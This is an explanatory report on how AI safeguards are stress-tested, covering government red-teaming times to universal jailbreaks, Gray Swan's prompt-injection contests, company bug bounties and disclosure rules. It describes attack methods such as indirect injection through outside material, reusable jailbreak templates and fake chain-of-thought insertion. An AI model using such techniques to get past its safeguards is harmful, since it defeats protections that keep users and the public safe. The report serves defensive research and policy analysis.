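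This doesn't show that people outperform machines. The institute could see the monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' decisions. Government testers also build automated attackers, and in their work with Anthropic they used one to turn a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. OpenAI's GPT-Red, described in the previous section, succeeded far more often than human red teamers at prompt injection. People seem to contribute most by deciding where to look and which weaknesses to combine, and software can then do much of the refining. Microsoft's team similarly concluded from its own work that automation helps teams test more widely but human judgement remains crucial.

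### Expert time to a universal jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute measures safeguards by how long its experts need to develop a universal jailbreak. This is more informative than whether they can develop one, because they have found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

The institute's best-known comparison covers two leading systems released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025. Testers attacked both to get help with biological misuse, and succeeding took 10 minutes on the first and over 7 hours on the second. Other results depend heavily on the topic. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by one of the institute's researchers, gives about 5 hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful content.

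| System | Forbidden material | Expert time |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed leading system | Biological misuse | 10 minutes, with a publicly known technique |
| Unnamed system released six months later | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours, with a new technique |
| System in Davies's comparison | Biological misuse | About 5 hours |
| The same system | Other harmful content | About 10 minutes |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Cyberattacks | 6 hours |
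| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Cyberattacks | Often within hours, in every round |

The table shows that some developers made jailbreaks much harder to find in at least one area, but not that the time needed to find one has kept rising since. The rows aren't comparable enough to show a trend. The early ones are about biology, which developers defend most heavily, and the later ones are about cybersecurity, where many harmless requests look like harmful ones. The testers' access also changed between exercises.

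Even the fortyfold increase is less certain than it sounds, because it compares one search with one other search. Suppose, as a simple model, that a team's chance of finding a jailbreak in the next minute stays the same however long it has already looked. The search time then follows an exponential distribution. For two such searches, let *x* be the observed ratio of times divided by the true ratio of average times. The probability that *x* is no larger than a given value *k* is

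P(x ≤ k) = k / (1 + k)

This probability reaches 97.5% at k = 39 and 2.5% at k = 1/39. An observed ratio of 40 is therefore compatible, at the 95% level, with a true ratio between about 1 and 1,600. Judging by timing alone, the two systems might have been almost equally hard to break. A real improvement is still likely, because the testers broke the first system with a technique that anyone could have looked up but needed a new one for the second.

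The institute expects a novice to need far longer than its experts. It also warns that a model's willingness to answer does not by itself make it dangerous, because the answer may be wrong or too advanced for a novice to use.

Testers can also measure effort in money. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, estimated what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the costs differed by more than a hundredfold. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both broke. The UK institute's testers repeatedly broke GPT-5.6 Sol that same summer, and their privileged access may explain much of the difference. A failed search shows only that the product can withstand that team with that budget.

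### Open contests

The security firm Gray Swan runs an online Arena where anyone can try to break AI models for prize money. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes the firm's contest to attack AI agents, which ran from March 8 to April 6, 2025, with a prize pool of $171,800. Almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models in 44 simulated settings, such as a medical assistant that must not disclose another patient's records. The organisers hid the models' names and added new settings each week. An AI judge made the first decision on each submission, and experts from the UK and US government institutes heard appeals.

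Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 succeeded. Every model failed at least once on every kind of forbidden behaviour. The success rate was about 3.4% per attempt, but Zou and colleagues report an average of 12.7% because they count successes per user session. By that measure, direct attacks in the chat succeeded 5.7% of the time. Attacks hidden in outside material, the greater worry for a company about to let its model read email, succeeded 27.1% of the time.

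There were fewer separate flaws than the 62,000 successes, because the same attack could succeed many times. The prizes rewarded the number of successful attacks as well as speed and first breaks, which encouraged entrants to reuse attacks that worked. One template, with only the harmful task changed, worked on 58% of the behaviours tested on Gemini 1.5 Flash and on 33% of those tested on Llama 3.3 70B. Attacks that beat the stronger models usually worked on weaker ones too, so a contest is useful even to developers whose models were not in it. When the organisers later ran 4,700 selected attacks against 19 models, the attacks also worked on two models that had not been in the contest.

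More capable models were not reliably harder to break. The UK institute found in the contest's data that models' scores on a difficult science exam explained only about 10% of the variation in their robustness. It attributes the strength of safeguards mainly to the effort developers put into them.

Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, has said that most targets in the company's first contest, in September 2024, were chatbots. Some open models from Chinese developers were broken within minutes. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours to break, but clever attackers usually managed it within about a day. The most successful participant was a lawyer from Melbourne. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports Fredrikson's view that developers have since made their models substantially more robust and that attackers now need much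 more technical skill.

That account is plausible, but Gray Swan sells testing to these developers, and the contests moved from chatbots to agents at the same time as the models improved. To attack an agent, a participant may have to build a scam website or plant a forum post that the agent will read, which takes technical skill even if the model is easily fooled. The need for more skill is therefore weak evidence that safeguards have become stronger.

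It does affect who takes part. Fredrikson says that fewer people are now both able and willing to do the work, and that Gray Swan has had to work hard to keep its community of about 15,000 from shrinking. Gray Swan relaunched its Arena on October 20, 2026, with beginners' challenges and training certificates, and successful participants can be invited to paid testing. The relaunch opened with the firm's largest contest so far, on prompt injections hidden in outside material. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI provided $300,000 in prizes, and new scenarios were due each week until November 2.

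Gray Swan's public Arena offers only models with guardrails. For some developers, Gray Swan also runs private contests, sometimes on models without guardrails, for vetted participants who sign confidentiality agreements. Both the Arena and the private contests use simulated environments. Gray Swan has people attack these environments to see whether an agent could escape, and it monitors what the agents do. The public Arena's rules require a person to direct each agent. Gray Swan bars participants who ignore an agent that has started doing things it shouldn't.

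Contest attacks can be reused as a fixed test. For the Gray Swan results in the first section, OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol with 1,810 attacks that people had devised in the Arena in early 2026. Both models came out later, so the participants could not adapt their attacks to either one.

### Flaws found, flaws repaired, harm prevented

People who call red teaming effective may mean that it finds flaws, that developers fix them, or that fewer people are harmed. The evidence for these three claims is very uneven.

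Red teaming by people is strongest for finding flaws. Government testers, contractors and contest participants have all found weaknesses in products that developers had already tested. Microsoft's review of over 100 products supports this, though it offers case studies and practical lessons rather than success rates. One of its lessons is that the work of securing AI systems will never be complete, which fits the UK institute's record.

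The evidence on repairs is mixed. OpenAI fixed the ChatGPT Agent flaws within one business day of CAISI's report. It also mitigated everything the four private firms found in GPT-5.6 before launch. By the end of the 2025 work on biological misuse, the UK institute judged that OpenAI's full set of safeguards had become substantially stronger. For GPT-5.6, however, OpenAI said only that it had worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks the institute had reported, and the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

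Retests of old attacks give a better idea of whether repairs last. When OpenAI tried previously reported cyber jailbreaks and systematic variations on known attacks against GPT-6 Astra, none produced a working exploit that met its criteria. 0DIN, a firm that collects jailbreaks from outside researchers, ran a similar check on Anthropic's models. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, counts 130 known jailbreaks that worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The Fable 5 count is a minimum because the model's suspension in June cut testing short, but so large a drop would be hard to explain without real repairs.

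Other weaknesses remain after they are discovered. In the 2025 contest, participants succeeded by inserting text that imitated a model's reasoning and made the model appear to have already approved the request. GPT-Red's very similar "Fake Chain-of-Thought" attack almost always worked on GPT-5.1, which OpenAI, one of the contest's sponsors, released after the contest.

None of these exercises measures how much harm was prevented. That would require knowing how many people would have misused an untested product, how many would have succeeded, and how many gave up because of the repairs. The best available argument is indirect. Late in the 2025 exercise, the UK institute's testers set off many moderation flags while developing a universal attack on OpenAI's biological safeguards. The testers were immune from bans, but a real attacker would probably have lost the account before finishing. This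 is a good reason to expect some protection, although the exercise included no attackers who could be banned.

If one company's model costs over $14,000 to jailbreak and a competitor's costs less than a hundredth of that, repairing the first may simply send attackers to the second. Davies reports that models with openly published weights were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. The UK institute takes this into account in its case for safeguards, arguing that strong protection on the most capable and widely used systems gives society time to prepare before dangerous abilities become cheap and widely available. On this view, red teaming delays some harm but does not prevent all of it.

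### The charge of "security theater"

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) surveyed recent red teaming exercises and the research literature in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*. They called some of the claims made for red teaming security theater, meaning a measure that reassures people without making them much safer. Companies and regulators used the term "red teaming" for very different activities, often with vague goals. Developers could choose which results to publish and did not have to fix the problems testers found. Feffer and colleagues accepted that companies might use red teaming well in private, but they objected to presenting it as a remedy for every possible risk. They proposed a list of questions for anyone who plans or reports an exercise.

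Defenders of red teaming reply that the practice has matured. Microsoft's team acknowledges "a healthy dose of skepticism" and responds by defining a threat model and testing whole products. OpenAI and Anthropic point to flaws that outsiders found, which the companies then fixed.

The criticism that red teaming has vague goals does not apply to the best recent exercises. The tests of GPT-5.6 had a stated threat model and a two-stage success criterion, and each scenario in the 2025 contest came with detailed conditions for success. The criticism is fair for the older style of claim, which gives the total hours of testing but not what the testers tried or found. For example, SC Media reports that OpenAI credited GPT-5 with about 5,000 hours of red teaming, and that at least three groups claimed to have jailbroken it after release. OpenAI's own account is that more than 5,000 hours went into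 testing the model's biological safeguards, so a jailbreak for some other kind of material would not contradict the figure.

A precise criterion can also mislead. The four private firms that tested GPT-6 Astra found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required a technique to unlock forbidden behaviour and leave the model able to do the work. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and it added mitigations. Someone who read only the firms' result would think the product more secure than OpenAI found it to be. It is also hard to tell how thoroughly the firms looked without knowing the number of hours or testers.

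The complaint about selective reporting still has merit. VentureBeat compared Claude Opus 4.5 with several OpenAI models and found that the companies had chosen different measures. Anthropic reported the share of prompt injections it prevented, while OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini gave scores for following the right instructions when two sets conflict. The UK institute doesn't name the systems in its 40-fold comparison, so customers can't use that result to choose between products. But OpenAI did publish the institute's finding that GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards had failed in every round, which a company interested only in appearances would have left out.

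*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* makes a different criticism, that current exercises focus too narrowly on flaws in the model. CAISI avoided this in the ChatGPT Agent case by attacking the product and the software around it. The case also supports the criticism, because a team that looked only at the model would have missed the most serious problem.

The criticism is strongest on the duty to repair flaws. Developers in the cases above repaired many of them, often quickly, but decided for themselves what was good enough to launch. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 although the UK institute expected further universal jailbreaks to be found. The US government's order over Claude Fable 5 shows that a state can step in after a release, but OpenAI and Anthropic both describe their testing agreements with the government institutes as voluntary.

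A developer can also decline the test altogether. Ticong reports, citing the *Financial Times*, that in September 2026 Anthropic did not let the UK institute examine Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, although the institute had tested the model's predecessor. The institute could still test the model later, but its findings could no longer change the safeguards before launch.

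## Bug bounties: what they pay for and what they have found

A bug bounty can stay open for as long as the product is on sale, whereas government testers and contractors usually get a few weeks or months with it. The company publishes its conditions, outsiders search for flaws in their own time, and the company pays only for reports that meet the conditions.

OpenAI opened its first bounty in April 2023. Hundreds of people signed up and found 14 flaws within 24 hours, according to *OpenAI will pay you to join its 'bug bounty program'* (Pringle, 2023). That bounty covered OpenAI's software but not misbehaviour by the model. OpenAI has since added separate bounties for hijacked agents and other abuse, and for universal jailbreaks.

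### From report to reward

A bounty's scope is the list of products and kinds of flaw that qualify. The owner of the reading assistant might pay for a way into other readers' accounts but not for a trick that reveals one ending. A researcher who finds something in scope has to prove it, usually by giving steps that the company's engineers can repeat. In its May 2026 policy on software flaws, Anthropic requires a working demonstration and pays nothing for a report too vague to reproduce.

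Public claims often lack that kind of proof. Kovacs reports in SecurityWeek that Anthropic reviewed the examples behind the disputed jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 and concluded that some of the text had not come from Fable 5 and the rest was general information anyone could look up.

Staff then triage the report, checking whether it is in scope, whether it is new, whether it works and how much damage the flaw could do. Anthropic promises to acknowledge software reports within three business days. If two people report the same flaw, only the first reproducible report earns a reward, and several flaws with the same underlying cause earn a single reward. A report that leads only to a warning in Anthropic's documentation can earn $100.

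### OpenAI's three programmes

OpenAI's oldest programme pays for ordinary software flaws. Its top reward rose from $20,000 to $100,000, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Offering $100K Bounties for Critical Vulnerabilities*. In November 2026 the advertised maximum became $172,000. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that the basic maximum is still $100,000 and the rest comes from bonuses, including one for high-quality reports and one for loyal researchers.

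OpenAI also raised its ordinary rewards. The midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average, and a critical flaw in ChatGPT can now earn up to $30,000 before bonuses. Few researchers will ever find a $100,000 flaw, so these increases probably do more to attract them than the $100,000 reward. *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026) reports that OpenAI also plans an AI-powered security sprint with outside researchers.

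The second programme opened in March 2026 and covers abuse even if it involves no conventional security flaw. Quinn gives its top reward as $7,500. OpenAI's *Introducing the OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty program* (2026) offers rewards for prompt injections that hijack another person's agent and make it do something harmful or leak that person's data. The hijack must work at least 50% of the time.

This threshold saves engineers from running an attack dozens of times to see it work once, but it also excludes some dangerous attacks. Suppose someone posts hostile text on a page that 1,000 people's agents read. At a success rate of 10%, the text would hijack about 100 agents, but a researcher who reported it could get only a discretionary reward. It is also hard to show in a few runs that an attack meets the threshold. Five successes in ten runs give a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 81% for the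 true rate, and 50 in 100 give one of 40% to 60%.

The same programme pays for reports of ways to evade an account ban, get past controls on automated use, or manipulate the signals OpenAI uses to decide how much to trust an account. These flaws produce no forbidden text, but they can let a banned attacker continue. Flaws that give users access to data or features without permission belong in the software programme. Staff from both programmes sort the reports and can transfer them between programmes, so a researcher who submits to the wrong one may still get paid.

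Jailbreaks are outside both programmes. OpenAI sends them to private campaigns on particular kinds of harm, such as biological weapons. Its *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak, a single prompt that got GPT-5 to answer all ten questions on biological and chemical dangers. The prompt had to work in a fresh chat without setting off moderation. The first team to get all ten answers using several prompts could earn $10,000.

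In 2026 OpenAI ran a similar bounty for GPT-5.5, again with a top reward of $25,000. On July 9 it doubled the reward to $50,000, added GPT-5.6 and made the programme ongoing. GPT-5.5 dropped out of scope after July 27. *OpenAI Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) gives no reason for the increase and no results from the earlier rounds. OpenAI may have doubled the reward because nobody had won, or because it wanted stronger applicants.

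### Why jailbreaks rarely qualify

In 2023 OpenAI said that problems with a model's behaviour "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. Similarly, under its 2026 safety rules, OpenAI may reward a flaw outside the listed categories if it leads directly to user harm and has a specific remedy.

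Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* gives other reasons for excluding jailbreaks. A jailbreak typically affects only the session of whoever uses it, which makes its impact on users hard to assess. Google also pays only the first person to report a flaw, and it is hard to decide when two jailbreaks are the same. If one reader gets the reading assistant to reveal an ending by asking in verse and another does so by asking in limericks, the owner could reasonably pay for one discovery or for two.

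The point about sessions is convincing when a chatbot swears at the person who provoked it, but much less so when a jailbreak produces instructions for a weapon, because the people in danger are not in the conversation. Duplicates are a problem, but a company can reduce it by fixing the questions in advance and paying only for a technique that gets the model to answer all of them, as OpenAI and Anthropic both do.

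Anthropic's maximum prize for such a technique has also risen, from $15,000 in 2024 to $25,000 in its May 2025 round and $35,000 in its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, which was running in May 2026. People accepted into the current programme get free use of a test copy of Anthropic's latest model with its live classifiers, and Anthropic pays more for more detailed and accurate answers. Like OpenAI, it makes participants sign confidentiality agreements.

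Google's AI bounty, which opened in October 2025, covers flaws that an attacker can exploit only by interacting with a model. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* lists data theft, unauthorised actions and model theft among the qualifying flaws. Before the launch, Google had paid more than $430,000 for reports on its AI products over about two years, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*.

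Microsoft started an AI bounty in October 2023, at first for the chatbot in its Bing search engine. It paid for ways to change the chatbot's behaviour for other users, but not for output that only the attacker would see.

| Company | Software flaws and agent abuse | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Software flaws, up to $100,000 before bonuses; hijacked agents and ban evasion, up to $7,500 | Universal biology jailbreaks, in a private programme, up to $50,000 |
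| Anthropic | Software flaws, with a working demonstration | Universal biology jailbreaks, by application, up to $35,000 |
| Google | AI flaws such as data theft and unauthorised actions, up to $30,000 | Excluded |
| Microsoft (2023 launch terms) | Flaws that affect other users of the chatbot, up to $15,000 | Excluded if only the attacker sees the output |
| Meta | Software flaws | Excluded |
| SpaceXAI | Software flaws | Excluded |

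The entries on jailbreaks for Meta and SpaceXAI are based on the survey by Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Since the summer of 2026, Anthropic has also had a channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5.

### What the jailbreak bounties found

Anthropic has published the most detailed results. In its first classifier bounty, it asked outsiders to find a single jailbreak that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was protected by a prototype of the classifiers. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and nobody won the $15,000 prize.

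Participants did get answers to individual questions. The prototype they tested refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so the result applies to a product that customers never used.

In February 2025 Anthropic put a more practical version online for a week and invited anyone to attack it. This time there were eight questions, all about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. All 339 had passed the first question, so the count probably leaves out people who tried and failed it.

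Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two days. One used a universal jailbreak and won $20,000, and another won $10,000 for being the first to pass every level by any means. Anthropic had promised only those two prizes but also paid the other two finishers, for a total of $55,000. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes the four winners as teams. Anthropic judged the jailbreak from one of the four borderline, because it needed substantial changes for some questions and the attacker had to supply parts of the final answer.

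The challenge was easier than a real attack. Participants learned immediately from an automated grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas someone trying to make a chemical weapon would have to test the instructions in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. On a live service, it could have investigated people who repeatedly triggered them and updated the classifiers in response.

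Anthropic reports that later red teaming of its next-generation classifiers, with 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours, found one high-risk vulnerability but no universal jailbreak. An external bounty of more than 1,000 hours before Fable 5's launch also found no universal jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek.

Three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government acted on the bypass found by Amazon's researchers. The bypass was narrow, so it did not contradict the bounty's results, and Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same software vulnerabilities. But because the bounty rewarded universal jailbreaks, it gave little warning of narrow ones, and this one was enough to take the product off the market for almost three weeks.

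OpenAI has published much less about outcomes. The 14 flaws found in 2023 show that outsiders could find software errors quickly, but they don't show how well OpenAI's biological safeguards withstand a paid attack.

### What an unclaimed prize proves

A company can use the hours of failed searching to estimate how hard a universal jailbreak is to find. Suppose people discover them at a constant average rate of λ per hour of work, whoever is working and whenever they do it. The chance of no discovery in *T* hours is then

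P(none) = e^(−λT)

The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

λ = ln(20) / T ≈ 3 / T

For 3,000 hours, the bound is one discovery per 1,000 hours. If the true rate were higher, a bounty with that many hours would have produced at least one discovery more than 95% of the time.

The same method gives a bound for each of Anthropic's exercises. The February challenge had one discovery, so its calculation uses the chance of at most one discovery.

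| Exercise | Condition for success | Hours | Universal jailbreaks | Highest constant rate (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bounty, prototype classifiers | Ten questions with one jailbreak | Over 3,000 | None | One per 1,000 hours |
| February 2025 challenge | Eight questions with one jailbreak | About 3,700 | One | One per 780 hours |
| Next-generation classifiers | A universal jailbreak | Over 1,700 | None | One per 570 hours |
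| Bounty before Fable 5's launch | A universal jailbreak | Over 1,000 | None | One per 330 hours |

These bounds are not very reassuring. A thousand hours is about six months' work for one person or a week's work for a team of 25, and a criminal group could do that much. Fable 5 has the weakest bound because its bounty was the shortest. Other testers attacked Fable 5 before launch, and Anthropic says the total came to thousands of hours without anyone finding a universal jailbreak. That strengthens the case for its safeguards, although Anthropic expects someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually.

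Readers cannot use the table to rank the systems either. If the first two had been equally hard to break, and people had found one universal jailbreak in the combined 6,700 hours, there would have been a 55% chance that they found it in the February challenge, because 55% of the hours went into that challenge. Finding none in the prototype and one in the February challenge is therefore almost no evidence that the prototype was stronger, though its very high refusal rate is a separate reason to think so.

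#### When the rate is not constant

The calculation assumes that an hour of work is equally productive whoever does it. Suppose that one participant in a hundred can find a universal jailbreak, in 50 hours on average, and that the other 99 never will. The 183 people in the first bounty averaged about 16 hours each. With that turnout, about 60% of bounties would end with the prize unclaimed. Participants overall would find one universal jailbreak per 5,000 hours of work, which is well within the bound, but a hostile expert would need only 50 hours on average.

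A company can reduce this problem by recruiting people with a record of breaking models and publishing how the hours were divided among them. If 20 proven experts spent 150 hours each and failed, that would be much stronger evidence than 3,000 people failing for an hour each, even though both total 3,000 hours.

The rate also changes as people learn. All four complete solutions in February came in the last two of the seven days. If each had been equally likely to arrive on any day, the chance of this would have been (2/7)⁴, or about 0.7%. The format explains some of the delay, since participants had to work through eight levels and Anthropic announced the prizes only on the third day. But people also get better at attacking a system the longer they study it, and the first five days would have been a poor guide to the next two.

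The bound applies only to what the participants knew at the time and to the version of the product they attacked. Someone may publish a new technique the day after a bounty closes, and an attacker can then copy it in minutes, which can make the old rate irrelevant.

It also doesn't account for people who never joined. At one discovery per 1,000 hours, a $15,000 prize pays an average of $15 an hour. A specialist who expected to need that long would probably take other work, while an attacker who wanted to use the jailbreak would have a reason to continue besides the prize. An expert who expected to succeed in 50 hours would expect to earn $300 an hour, so the prize should have tempted at least some of the most dangerous people to take part. This is a modest reason for confidence, and it depends on those people having heard of the bounty and been allowed in.

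### What a bounty costs

Studies of ordinary software suggest that bounties are good value. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined about three years of rewards for two web browsers. Google had paid about $580,000 for 501 flaws in Chrome, or about $1,160 per flaw, and Mozilla had paid about $570,000 for 190 flaws in Firefox, or about $3,000 per flaw. Bounty reports accounted for 28% of the fixed flaws listed in Chrome's security advisories and 24% of those in Firefox's.

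Each programme cost about $190,000 a year in rewards, not counting the salaries of the staff who read the reports. Finifter and colleagues judged that this compared well with the cost of hiring full-time security researchers. Mozilla paid a fixed sum per flaw, while Google usually paid little but sometimes a great deal. OpenAI's reward scale, with its rare $100,000 payments, looks more like Google's.

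Jailbreak bounties can be even cheaper per hour of attack. In February 2025, Anthropic paid $55,000 in prizes for about 3,700 hours of attacks, or roughly $15 an hour. At an assumed contractor rate of $100 an hour, the same time would have cost $370,000. The hours are not of equal quality, and 335 of the 339 participants received no prize.

That saving depends on people continuing to accept poor odds. FAR.AI estimated that finding a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would cost at least $14,000. A researcher who spent that much on one search would need at least a 40% chance of success to break even on Anthropic's $35,000 prize, or 28% on OpenAI's $50,000 prize. Free access to the model and partial rewards make it easier to break even.

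Returns also diminish as a programme gets older. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2017), Maillart, Zhao and colleagues found that the chance of discovering another flaw falls so quickly that a company can hardly raise its rewards fast enough to compensate. A larger crowd brings more kinds of expertise but more competition for each reward. Researchers therefore have good reason to move to newly opened programmes, where the easy flaws have not yet been found.

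An old bounty may receive fewer reports because its best participants have left, even if the product still has serious flaws. Frequent updates to language model products bring new flaws and can draw researchers back. OpenAI's November 2026 changes encourage this with bonus pools for people who test newly launched features. Anthropic does nearly the opposite for software flaws, treating features released as a preview or beta as non-core for their first month.

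Jailbreaks may not run out in the same way, because fixing one may leave similar ones working. The form of the prize also matters. OpenAI's 2025 reward went only to the first person to succeed, so someone who found a second universal jailbreak might have earned nothing, whereas Anthropic pays for each new one.

### Machine-written reports

Language models have made bug reports much easier to produce, but the reports are often wrong. In March 2026 Google warned of a surge in AI-generated reports, some of which described flaws that did not exist. By early October it had stopped taking reports of product vulnerabilities through its bounty for open-source software (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). Google explained that automated submissions had risen sharply, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (Martin, 2026, *Google stopped paying for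 tails*). Google plans an update in early 2027.

Google froze its open-source bug bounty after low-quality AI-generated reports overwhelmed its reviewers, according to Markovic (2026) in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*. Hale (2026) reports in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* that GitHub, where programmers store and share code, had split its bounty into a public and a private scheme in July after a similar flood of reports.

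Companies spend money checking invalid reports even though they pay no reward for them, while producing one may cost the sender a few cents of computing time. Suppose checking each report takes an engineer an hour, which costs $100. The company then spends $500 on checking for each real flaw if one report in five is valid, and $5,000 if only one in fifty is. The second figure is more than four times the average Chrome reward in Finifter and colleagues' study.

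Companies are trying to make researchers check their own reports before sending them. Anthropic reserves the right to close false or purely theoretical reports written by AI, and requires researchers to validate every flaw themselves. OpenAI now pays more for high-quality reports, and says that a reliable demonstration helps engineers isolate the bug and develop a fix. Rewards for quality won't stop someone from sending a thousand reports in the hope that one pays, but they give careful researchers a reason to continue.

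The many reports also include real discoveries. Three researchers at Hacktron, a small Indian firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of a Claude model, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities in open-source software that its models had found and people had reviewed. It knew of patches for 629, or about 12%. Maintainers may have fixed others without telling Anthropic, and some had not had long to respond. Even so, these figures support Martin's view that checking and repairing flaws now matters more than producing reports. His employer sells security software and has an interest in promoting that view.

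Safeguards can hinder bug bounty work. Anthropic counts bug bounties among the high-risk uses that Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers should block until the company can better identify legitimate users. An honest researcher may therefore have to search for flaws with a weaker model.

Jailbreak bounties should be easier to protect from a flood of submissions, because software can run each submitted prompt against the fixed questions and grade the answers. Anthropic used an automatic grader this way in the February 2025 challenge. The grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and Anthropic later estimated that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different outcome on a second run. A company still needs people to check the apparent winners.

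Many jailbreak bounties admit only selected applicants. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it kept its round invite-only so it could give participants timely feedback. Selection keeps the number of reports manageable, but it can exclude talented outsiders. In 2025, OpenAI asked applicants for a track record, which might have ruled out the Melbourne lawyer who did best in Gray Swan's first contest.

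## Reporting, grading and repairing a jailbreak

Someone who finds a jailbreak outside a bounty programme has to work out whom to tell. Suppose a teacher discovers a way to get the ending of any novel from the reading assistant. The assistant's owner can fix its own product, but the technique may also work on other products that use the same model, and perhaps on other companies' models. The teacher may have broken the terms of use by testing the technique, and may not know whom else they are allowed to tell.

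### Who may report, and on what terms

Anthropic's terms depend on the reporting route. The confidentiality agreement for its paid biology bounty lets participants say that the programme exists and that they take part in it. They need Anthropic's permission to disclose a jailbreak outside the programme, even after the company has fixed it, or to reveal the test questions or details of the classifiers. Anthropic may keep and publish their submissions indefinitely. OpenAI's agreement is similarly broad, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a clause that covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

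Anthropic also has a public form for universal biology jailbreaks, and the rules of its software bounty list an email address for other kinds. The channel for cyber jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5 has the most open terms. It pays nothing, but anyone can use it without signing a confidentiality agreement. They can also publish the finding after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and report the same jailbreak to other companies.

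In August 2026 Barton-Cooper and Gleave argued that researchers outside the bounty programs had nowhere safe to report a jailbreak that helps with weapons of mass destruction. Their claim is too strong for biology, given Anthropic's form, but the criticism fits other companies. Google offers a thumbs-down button and a form for unlawful content, but it doesn't acknowledge feedback sent through the button or promise to act on reports made through the form. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

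People who report jailbreaks also face legal risk, because trying to obtain harmful output usually breaks a developer's usage policy. The US Justice Department said in 2022 that it would no longer seek charges against good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law. According to CyberScoop, HackerOne, which runs bounties for many companies, wants to extend similar protection to people who study flaws in AI, including unsafe behaviour. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that companies adopting HackerOne's 2026 "safe harbor" promise not to sue over good-faith research and to relax restrictive terms of service for it. The promise covers only systems that the company owns or controls, so even if the reading assistant's owner had adopted it, the developer of the underlying model could still take action against the teacher.

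In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel (2025) called on developers to protect independent researchers. A voluntary promise provides some of that protection, but it helps least at the companies most likely to object to being tested.

The developer that receives a report usually grades it. Anthropic grades submissions to its biology bounty with an internal marking scheme and has sole discretion over the decision. Although Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers before release, he and Barton-Cooper describe companies that dispute the severity of findings and set repair timetables on their own. They note that a company that advertises how well its model resists attack has a reason to play down a successful attack. They also suspect that some companies leave reports unanswered because a written record could help someone sue them for negligence.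 That is possible, but a safety team might also fail to reply because it is overworked.

### Reasons for secrecy

Confidentiality matters mainly because someone could copy a jailbreak before the developer has blocked it. Even after a repair, similar jailbreaks may still work, and a description of the old one would help people find them. The test questions and the design of the classifiers stay useful to attackers even longer.

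Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept much of this. Under their proposal, full prompts and harmful outputs would stay confidential, but researchers could describe their work in general terms once a fix was in place or a set period had passed. Researchers could also tell governments and other affected companies. Developers would publish their marking schemes and preferably allow appeals to an independent expert. They would keep reporting channels open all year for many kinds of harm, and regularly share jailbreaks and fixes with each other.

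The exception for other companies is the most convincing part of the proposal. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* asks researchers who find a software flaw affecting several AI services to report it separately to each organisation, but the company's bounty terms forbid them to disclose jailbreaks outside the programme without consent. Separate reports make more sense for jailbreaks too, because the same jailbreak can work on several companies' products. The large developers have agreed to exchange such information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but outsiders can't tell how much they use the agreement.

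Strict terms may also reduce the number of reports. Some people who discussed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty online objected to being silenced, and one said the subject was in their area but the agreement was a lot to ask. Anthropic has warned that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market.

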